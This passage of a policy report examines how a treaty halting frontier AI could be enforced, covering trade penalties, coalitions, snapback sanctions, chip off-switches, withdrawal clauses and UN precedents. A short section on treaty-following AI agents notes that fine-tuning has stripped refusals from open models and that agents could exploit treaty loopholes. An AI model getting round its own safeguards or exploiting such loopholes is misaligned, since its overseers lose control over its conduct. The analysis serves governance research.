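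A body like the Financial Action Task Force could grade countries on how well they track AI chips and supervise training runs. Cloud providers, insurers and banks could use the grades to decide whether to do business there. Governments could set up the body without ratifying a treaty. It would probably work best on countries that need foreign investment, and would be weaker against governments that can do without it. North Korea remains on the task force's black list, and Iran has not completed most of its 2016 action plan. Powerful countries may not be listed at all. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but never blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

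### Climate clubs

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed using tariffs to make countries join a climate agreement. Members of his "climate club" would each set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a model of the world economy in which each of 15 regions joins only if joining raises its national income.

In one example, the club requires a carbon price of $25 a ton, all other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff on non-members, the United States is better off outside by $8.2 billion a year, because it benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own. With a 4% tariff, it is better off inside by $44.1 billion a year. Of this $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariffs it would face as an outsider, and $36.7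 billion comes from the tariffs it could charge the remaining outsiders.

Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. No region joined without a tariff.

| Required carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Tariff that achieves all or nearly all the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | None up to 10% |

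At medium tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 club, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. A treaty requiring a complete halt to frontier AI could fail in the same way, restraining development less than a milder treaty that more countries joined.

The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, so punishing them is profitable in it. An extra 1% US tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1% and lowers China's by 0.018%. But China answered American tariffs with its own in 2018 and 2025. The United States in the example would be $7.4 billion better off inside the club even without its $36.7 billion tariff gain, so retaliation would have to cost it more than $44.1 billion to keep it out.

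Later work still supports the idea that penalties work much better when a country can escape them by joining. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimates that a climate club could achieve 33 to 68% of the benefit of ideal worldwide carbon pricing, while border taxes on the carbon in imports, with no exemption for joining, achieve only 3.4%.

### When joining starts to pay

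A simple example shows how the size of an AI coalition affects an outsider's choice. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a country's exports to all markets are worth 20% of its GDP. Members of the treaty exclude it from trade in a way that destroys half the value of its exports to them. Staying out is worth 3% of GDP, because its AI companies can keep building. If members buy a share m of its exports, exclusion costs it

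0.5 × 20% × m = 10% × m

of GDP. Joining pays once this exceeds 3%, which happens when members buy more than 30% of the country's exports.

| Share of exports bought by members | Cost of exclusion (% of GDP) | Gain from joining (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −2 |
| 20% | 2 | −1 |
| 30% | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 5 |

Each new member makes exclusion more costly for the countries still outside. A country that sells 25% of its exports to members would stay out, but if a neighbour that buys another 10% joined, the country would do better to join too. If the neighbour later left, the country would have a reason to leave as well.

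The tipping point depends heavily on how much a country gains by staying out. If staying out is worth 8% of GDP, members would have to buy 80% of the country's exports, and above 10% no coalition would be large enough. Countries that export little relative to their GDP are also hard to pressure into joining. US exports are only about 11% of GDP, so exclusion by the entire world would cost the US 5.5% of GDP, and the tipping point would be about 55% even if staying out were worth only 3% of GDP.

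Retaliation by outsiders raises the threshold further. If it halved the value of a new member's exports to them, the country in the table would gain from joining only once members bought more than 65% of its exports.

In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any government that understands superintelligence would want to join a ban for its own survival. They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons, hasn't used them. If they are right, persuasion may work better than tariffs. But a government that puts the danger at 5% and the chance of great power at 95% might still go ahead with development, so they also want penalties.

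### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which together buy roughly a quarter of the world's imports. A typical country excluded from both markets would therefore be just short of the 30% tipping point in the example. Losing access to the European Union's market as well would take most countries past it.

The MIRI team argues that such a coalition could work even if some countries never joined. If the United States, China and their close allies were members, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. It could no longer rent large numbers of them, because members would monitor their own data centres. Its existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

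A state that stays out of the treaty could undermine it even without building superintelligence. Companies from member countries could move forbidden research there, and experts might follow for higher pay. The holdout's own AI companies could also undercut competitors that had to pay for inspections. Proposed remedies include banning imports of the holdout's AI services, offering former AI developers funded jobs in safer fields, and sharing intelligence about suspicious projects. Members would also have to pay to monitor the holdout, which could discourage smaller countries from joining early.

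Better training methods could weaken the chip cutoff. At the speed assumed earlier, a holdout with 5,000 H100s would need about 15 months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, then two years later the holdout could reach the same capability with a run of about 51 days. Progress would probably be slower once the leading countries had stopped contributing. The MIRI team thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. But the holdout would have no duty to restrict its research, so members would have to keep watching it.

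The argument is convincing for a country with few chips and no chip industry. It is less helpful on how to recruit China or the United States, because the plan needs both from the start.

### A coalition of middle powers

A draft agreement published in late 2025 would start without either superpower. It is meant for middle powers, countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada that have substantial economies but can't match the superpowers in AI. Its drafters argue that these countries would otherwise have to ally with a superpower and hope that it controlled superintelligence and then respected their sovereignty.

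Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. Penalties would grow as an outsider pursued more dangerous research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, the draft would also recognise a right of self-defence. An outsider could escape the penalties by accepting inspections and limits, for which the draft suggests using the main technical articles of the MIRI draft.

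The draft specifies in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would impose the penalties together. Outsiders would know what to expect, and any retaliation would be spread across the coalition. Without such a rule, the first country to impose sanctions on Washington or Beijing would probably bear most of the retaliation.

The agreement would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. On 2025 figures, the European Union and India together would meet both requirements, with about 21% of GDP and 23% of the population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada together would have more than a quarter of the GDP but only about 9% of the population, so the population requirement would stop a small group of rich countries from putting the agreement into effect on their own.

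Waiting for these thresholds keeps early signatories from angering a superpower while they are still weak. But a coalition with 20% of the world's GDP would buy only around 20% of a typical country's exports, too little to make joining worthwhile in the example above. It would have more influence over its neighbours. Turkey, for instance, sends about 40% of its exports to the European Union.

GDP and population are also poor measures of power over AI. The European Union and India would control ASML's lithography machines, but not Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory chips. A threshold based on chip supply would be closer to the Montreal Protocol, which required members to account for two-thirds of the consumption the treaty was meant to limit.

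The drafters hope that pressure would eventually persuade the superpowers to join as well. If the coalition were large enough, either superpower could badly isolate its rival by joining first, so both would have a reason to join. They admit that this has to happen early, because even complete isolation might not stop a government that expected to reach superintelligence soon.

### Certifying whole countries

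*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need adequate AI laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The laws might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

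Certified countries could refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones and refuse to import their products that rely on AI. Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments meet international safety standards, and it can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its government doesn't meet them.

Trager and colleagues would also let the organisation require each certified country to write these trade restrictions into law. A country that kept trading with uncertified ones could lose its certificate. This addresses the problem that nobody wants to impose penalties, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. But they acknowledge that the system could break down if a few large markets left. Countries that depended on those markets would have less reason to keep enforcing the restrictions.

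A ban on products made with uncertified AI would be particularly hard to enforce. Customs officers can check where a car was assembled, but not which model helped to design it. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on a similar ban on products made with CFCs. A ban on selling AI services directly would be easier to enforce, although it wouldn't keep out open models that anyone can download.

Certification would suit poorer countries better than many other proposals, because the organisation could monitor their companies for them. Countries with leading AI companies would use their own regulators, which would reduce the risk of leaking trade secrets to foreign inspectors, but other countries would have to trust those regulators. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified government could still run a secret military project.

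### Access to chips and AI as a reward

The MIRI team suggests rewarding members with access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications. Richer members would also share costs and give technical help to poorer ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

Peaceful help can be misused. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Offering monitored access to another member's data centre would be safer than supplying the hardware, just as renting chips to China would be safer than selling them.

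But a country may not much value access to AI that someone else can cut off. In June 2026, a US export-control order required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

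Access to the coalition's AI could also become a weaker reward for joining over time. If members stopped improving their most capable models and a holdout didn't, the holdout might eventually have better AI than the coalition could offer. Access would then appeal mainly to countries too far behind to build their own.

### Picking off members one by one

The main objection to the middle-power agreement is that Washington or Beijing could pressure its members separately. In the earlier example, a country that sells 35% of its exports to members gains only 0.5% of GDP by joining, so an outside threat or bribe worth slightly more would be enough to pull it away. If the country sold 80% of its exports to members, the threat or bribe would have to be worth more than 5% of GDP. The coalition would therefore be easiest to break up when it was new.

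According to Brookings, the United States could apply such pressure by attaching conditions to licences for advanced chips, tightening cloud contract terms, imposing tariffs on semiconductors, or using its security relationships to discourage participation. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, warned that countries in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not publicly known whether officials sent it. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording is broad enough to also cover a middle-power coalition.

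Middle powers have some leverage in return. American technology companies depend on European lithography machines, South Korean memory and Japanese materials. Brookings advises against using these supplies as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The 2025 draft, however, would have middle powers use them that way if a superpower refused to stop.

Recent politics gives little reason to expect such unity. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together, but The Interpreter's *Middle powers talk big* describes their governments as unwilling to act on this. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, yet the European Union joined in June. Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (2026) predicts that coalitions of middle powers would produce "inertia and more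 chaos", and advises them to use their leverage with Washington instead. A guest commentary for the British think tank RUSI is more hopeful, noting that more than 85% of world trade doesn't involve the United States. Trade with other countries would help members replace lost American customers, but not American chips or military protection.

The middle-power drafters accept that this is a gap in their first version. One suggested remedy is a very heavy penalty for members that defect. The drafters put more weight on conviction. They argue that a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even the best outcome of a superintelligence race was permanent domination by the United States or China. This is plausible for a government that holds the belief firmly, but elections can replace it within a few years. A heavy penalty for leaving would outlast a change of government, though it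 would also make countries more reluctant to join.

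## Automatic penalties and the rules on leaving

A coalition is easiest to divide when its members must decide whether to punish each breach as it happens. A treaty can avoid that decision by having penalties take effect unless governments agree to stop them. It can also build the penalty into something the violator depends on, such as its chips. A government that dislikes either kind of penalty may still try to leave the treaty.

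### Snapback

A snapback clause restores penalties unless a decision is made to stop them. The best-known example comes from the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. According to UN News (2025), any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned.

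This reversed the effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under the deal, the Council would instead vote on a resolution to keep sanctions off, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. Any one of them could bring the sanctions back, however the other 14 members voted.

A country still had to trigger snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025, less than two months before the clause expired. Snapback may have seemed too drastic for the earlier breaches, because they could use it only once and it restored all the old sanctions together.

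On 19 September 2025, the Security Council rejected a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, it voted down a Russian-Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin (United Nations, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

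Russia and China refused to accept the result. The old resolutions provided for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved the members the UN secretary-general proposed. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Eight days earlier, the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Council again (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Russia maintains that the 2015 resolution expired in October 2025 and left no legal basis for further meetings (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

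The sanctions therefore remain formally in force, but their enforcement depends on governments that support them. They have not brought inspectors back to Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, though war makes it hard to judge the effect of sanctions alone.

An AI treaty would need to protect the monitors as well as the penalties, for example by keeping inspectors in office until the parties agreed on replacements. It would also need a shorter delay before penalties take effect than Iran's snapback period, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP a week before that period ended.

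If either member of the MIRI draft's two-member council could trigger the penalties alone, an accusation would be enough to punish a country. A published finding by inspectors would be a safer trigger. Penalties could then follow unless both council members agreed to stop them, so an accused council member could no longer block them alone. The first penalty could be a measure that is easy to restore, such as chip export controls that members had suspended as a reward for joining.

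### Chips with expiring licences

Sanctions depend on banks and customs officers in many countries, whereas a chip could in principle stop working without their help. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of tiny security circuits in each new AI chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key, and the signed number is the licence. The circuit checks the signature and adds a set number of operations to its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks a small but essential part of the chip's work.

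The chip stops when no licence arrives, so nobody has to send an "off" signal to a machine that may be hidden and disconnected from the internet. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

The size of each licence determines how much a violator can do after the authoriser stops renewing it. The figures below are for chips as fast as an H100, running at the speed assumed earlier.

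| Work covered by the last licence | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 week | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

With weekly licences, 10,000 chips would stop after 3% of a run of 10^26 FLOP, but by then they would have done three times the computing that the MIRI draft allows. Daily licences would stop the chips sooner, but a broken connection could shut down a hospital's AI system by the next morning. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. The circuits also can't detect what a chip is computing, so the authoriser would still need inspectors to know when to refuse a licence.

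The hardest political question is who controls the keys. Anyone who stole them could unlock every chip, and destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends dividing control among several parties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for training runs, in which chips start only when all the parties have signed, and calls it speculative.

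Suppose there are n keyholders and a licence needs m signatures. A thief would need m keys to forge a licence, and n − m + 1 keyholders could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If there are five keyholders and all must sign, any one of them could shut down every chip in the system. If three signatures are enough, stopping a violator takes three refusals. A treaty between two countries must either require both signatures, which lets each country switch off the other's chips, or require only one, which lets neither do so.

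*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates off-switches as needing research and development, and control by several governments as speculative, with no prototype. Some components exist. The H100, for example, can already check that its basic software is genuine. But the paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If companies started in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The roughly 20 million AI chips already in use would not have the necessary circuits.

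Governments also distrust such switches. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied this and argued that kill switches would help hackers. Beijing has reason to be suspicious, because the same technology could enforce American export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose main aim is to limit the ability of adversaries, "in particular China", to buy or build advanced chips. A treaty with China would have to put the same switches in American and Chinese chips and give Beijing one of the keys.

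### Switches, hostages and deposits

Scher and colleagues mention two other ways to discourage withdrawal that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. Or they could keep important chips in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. A cash deposit would work the same way.

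| Penalty | Trigger | Who controls it | Ready in 2026? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | No renewal | One or more authorisers | No | Stolen or lost keys |
| Mutual kill switches | Either side's decision | The rival | No | Use in an unrelated crisis |
| Jointly guarded sites at home | Inspectors cut the power | Inspectors and the host | Yes | Host removes the inspectors |
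| Chips in a third country | Breach or withdrawal | Host government | Yes | Host seizes them for itself |
| Cash deposit | Breach finding | Neutral bank | Yes | False accusation |

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include expiring licences. Permanently disabling 100,000 H100 chips by mistake would waste about $3 billion at 2025 prices, while leaving them idle for a week would cost about $34 million at the rental price used earlier. A government might also disable its rival's chips at the start of a war unrelated to AI. If its own military depended on similar chips, it would have to expect the same in return.

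Cutting the power is cruder but already works. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort when inspectors can't establish what a site is doing, since an operator can turn off a whole building from a single point. Keeping the power off is difficult because the host country's soldiers could remove the inspectors and restore it within an hour. A jointly guarded site in the host country therefore mainly provides a warning.

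Chips held abroad are a better guarantee, because their owner could recover them only with the host's permission or by invading. Iran's shipment of about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 is a partial precedent. But it is hard to think of a host that both the United States and China would trust with their most valuable computers, and few governments would send their military systems abroad.

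A deposit would remove the need for other governments to agree on sanctions. In the earlier example of a secret training run worth $100 billion, the penalty had to exceed $400 billion because both detection and enforcement were uncertain. If a neutral bank had to hand over the deposit as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach, only the one-in-two chance of detection would matter, and $200 billion would be enough. China could pay that out of its foreign reserves, the United States could borrow it, and both could keep the interest on their deposits.

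Deposits between hostile states have worked on a smaller scale. In 1981 Iran and the United States agreed to put $1 billion of Iranian money in an account with a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, to pay American claims upheld by a tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but the tribunal later found that Iran had not done so since 1992. A treaty that relied on deposits should therefore collect the full amount at the start. It should also keep forfeited money away from the accuser, who would otherwise profit from a false charge. But after Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, China would be wary of leaving $200 billion anywhere the United States could reach it. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy might also be willing to lose its deposit.

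### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal would build the restraint into AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that would follow a government's instructions unless doing so broke a designated treaty. Nobody would need to impose a penalty, because the agent would refuse the forbidden work. The proposal covers agents used by states and leaves those used by private companies for later.

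This could also make whistleblowing more likely. If the AI agents on a secret project refused to help with a forbidden training run, the project would need more people, any of whom might report it.

Treaties are often ambiguous, though, and an agent could misread one or find a loophole. Under the proposal, agents could apply the ordinary international rules of interpretation, or a special body could settle disputes over meaning. A government could also use a different agent. Researchers have repeatedly removed the refusals from open models with a little further training, so other states would need to check which system was running on the violator's chips. This requires much the same access as checking for a secret training run.

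Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably build treaty-following agents as capable as the AI systems of 2024, given a few years of work. They say that making much more capable systems follow treaties may be as hard as alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If developers could solve alignment, much of the reason for banning superintelligence would disappear. Treaty-following agents are therefore more promising for milder agreements, such as a promise not to attack power grids, than for enforcing a halt.

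### How states leave treaties

A government that expects a penalty can often lawfully leave the treaty before the penalty applies. The table compares how much notice a government must give before leaving under four past treaties and two proposed AI agreements.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give a reason? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, ending no earlier than 1936 | No | Japan, 1934 |
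| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Yes | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | United States, 2001 |
| Paris climate agreement (2015) | One year, after an initial three years | No | United States, twice |
| Finke's AI agreement | Four months | Yes | Proposal |
| MIRI draft | 12 months, plus surrender of chips | Yes | Proposal |

Having to give a reason for leaving is rarely much of an obstacle, because arms treaties typically let a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

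In some circumstances, a government could leave even a treaty with no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. But Article 62 makes a narrow exception for unforeseen changes that transform a state's obligations. Finke thinks this exception could apply to an AI agreement if a country outside it had a realistic chance of developing better AI than its members.

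### North Korea's exit

In March 1993, during a dispute with the IAEA over inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it shut down its reactor and put about 8,000 spent fuel rods into storage under international monitoring. The rods, which stayed in North Korea, held enough plutonium for several bombs.

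The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. It extracted the plutonium from the rods and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Many governments still regard the withdrawal as invalid, as Finke notes, but this has not affected the weapons programme.

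The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea within a week of its first nuclear test and tightened them repeatedly. By the end of 2017 they covered most of the country's exports, which fell by more than 80% the following year. By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, and in early 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. Enforcement has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring the sanctions, whose final report had documented Russia's own violations, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026).

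Iran may be the next to leave the NPT. Its parliament debated withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the head of a parliamentary committee said several bills were ready for the country's leaders to decide on, according to RIA Novosti's *Iran has prepared several bills on leaving the NPT, says deputy* (2026). An analyst quoted in The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025) had suggested that disagreement over snapback might keep Iran in the treaty, since a government that denies the sanctions have returned has less reason to leave in protest. An automatic penalty that everyone recognised might have led Iran to leave sooner.

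### Would a state sign Article XV?

When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had already stored the fuel for its first bombs. Article XV of the MIRI draft is meant to stop a state from leaving with a similar stockpile of AI chips. A state could withdraw for the usual "extraordinary events", but it would have to give 12 months' notice. In that time it would have to move all its registered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would remain open to protective action, such as sabotage or military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

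Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. China's estimated 2 million H100-equivalents were worth roughly $60 billion at 2025 prices. Since the register includes even small clusters, China would lose most of the chips it used for lawful services as well as those it could use for a forbidden training run. The United States would have even more to lose.

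A country with few chips might still sign, especially if membership gave it access to other members' computing power. The United States and China would probably sign only if each feared the other's departure more than it valued its own freedom to leave. That is possible, because the clause would bind both. But governments usually want a way out in case their assessment changes, and Finke expects this to matter particularly for AI, where views of the risks and benefits may shift quickly. He warns that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

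This problem is acute in the MIRI draft, because a council member would face harsher treaty terms for leaving openly than for cheating. China, for example, would have to surrender its chips if it gave notice, but it could keep them if it stayed, trained a forbidden model and vetoed the breach finding. The United States could take protective action in either case, so China would have little reason to give a year's notice.

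Surrender also requires cooperation from a government that has chosen to leave the treaty. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty doesn't cancel duties that have fallen due, so a state that kept its chips would still be in breach. North Korea ignored a similar legal objection. The surrender clause would be much more credible if the chips were already abroad or needed licences from other countries, but a government that objected to the clause would probably object to those arrangements too.

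Finke's four months of notice are meant instead to let members resume development in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a 12-month wait could leave members behind. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would have members stop the outsider. The right notice period therefore depends on whether members can stop outside projects, and Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

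### Ending an agreement on purpose

Members may also want to end a halt because it has achieved its purpose. Finke examined eight earlier arms and environmental agreements and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. A halt on AI needs such a rule more than most agreements do, because members would forgo large benefits for as long as it lasted.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then. Developers could spend the final year preparing to race, and the game theory described earlier suggests that a known end date also weakens the incentive to comply before it arrives. Ending the halt only after a long period without AI accidents is also flawed, because a safe record with restricted systems is weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also deliberately cause an accident.

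A test of the safety methods themselves would be more relevant but hard to design. Finke describes an example in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

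Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the restrictions first and the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control, and members would then have to agree on them. The compute limit would rise in steps as the conditions were met. If members couldn't agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end.

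Deadlock would therefore favour whoever wanted to resume development, since a single large state could refuse both the conditions and the extension. The MIRI draft has the opposite default because it has no end date and changing it requires consensus on the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could keep the limits in place long after the other considered them unnecessary. The state that wanted them lifted would then have to surrender its chips under Article XV or break the treaty.

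## Collective security and the use of force

If a government leaves the treaty and keeps its chips despite sanctions, other states can stop it only by force. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Security Council authorisation is the UN's version of collective security, in which a group of states commits to act together against any state that threatens the peace. Because the United States and China can each veto a Council decision, the AI proposals that allow force rely mainly on self-defence, which they interpret much more broadly than usual.

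### How the Security Council authorises force

Under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can find a threat even if nobody has broken a law. In 2014, for example, it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. Under Article 41, it can then order all UN members to take measures short of force, such as an embargo. If it considers those measures inadequate, it can turn to military action under Article 42 without trying sanctions first.

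Under the UN Charter, governments were meant to keep troops available to the Security Council, but none has ever signed an agreement to do so. In practice the Council authorises willing states to fight and can't compel the others to join them.

A Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. If inspectors found 10,000 undeclared chips in a Chinese warehouse, China could veto any sanctions or force against it.

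### Abyssinia, Korea and Kuwait

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, formally had a tougher rule: its Covenant treated an illegal war by one member as an act of war against all the others, who promised to cut off trade with the attacker immediately. When Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935, the League found it in breach within four days, whereas the IAEA took three years to reach a finding on Iran. But the League's sanctions, which began in November, left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France still hoped for Italy's help against Germany, and neither wanted to fight Italy over Abyssinia. Italian troops captured Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

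The Soviet Union made the UN's first collective war possible by mistake. In June 1950 it was boycotting the Security Council, where it could have vetoed action, in protest at Taiwan's hold on China's seat. Two days after North Korea invaded the South, the Council recommended that members help repel the attack, and 16 countries sent combat troops under American command. The Soviet delegate returned in August. That November the General Assembly adopted a procedure for recommending force when a veto blocks the Council, but its recommendations are not binding. By then China had entered the war because the American-led forces were approaching its border. The fighting lasted until 1953, killed more than two million people and ended with the front line close to the original border.

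Kuwait is the best case for the system. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, and the Council ordered an almost complete embargo four days later. On 29 November it voted 12 to 2, with China abstaining, to authorise "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and had freed Kuwait by the end of February. This was possible because no permanent member was protecting Iraq. Even so, five and a half months passed between the invasion and the bombing. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete about seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

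The ceasefire terms went further than any arms treaty. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and its long-range missiles under inspection, and the embargo would continue until it did. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission destroyed large amounts of equipment, although Iraq obstructed them for years. Iraq had less reason to cooperate after the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said in 1997 that disarmament alone should not end the sanctions. In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without a new Council vote. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

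### The Baruch Plan

Diplomats tried to remove the veto from arms control at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the UN that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities. Violators would face "condign punishment", and no permanent member could use its veto to escape it. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

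The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order, putting a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

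Stalin was already building his own bomb and may never have accepted any plan that stopped him. Baruch's terms also gave him good reasons to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. Most UN members sided with Washington, so giving up the veto meant accepting the judgement of an American-led majority. Dean Acheson, the US official who had overseen the report behind the plan, disliked the punishment clause. He thought it added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war with or without it, and that it would almost certainly make the Soviets reject the treaty.

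The MIRI draft keeps a veto over collective decisions but lets either superpower use force without the council's approval. Neither superpower would have to submit to a hostile majority, so both might find these terms easier to accept than the Soviet Union found those of the Baruch Plan. However, a state could be punished without the collective judgement that Baruch wanted to require first.

### What an alliance promises

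Collective security targets members that break the rules, whereas an alliance defends its members against attack, usually from outside. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must help, but only with "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. They have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NATO's promise is credible largely because allies station troops in the countries most at risk.

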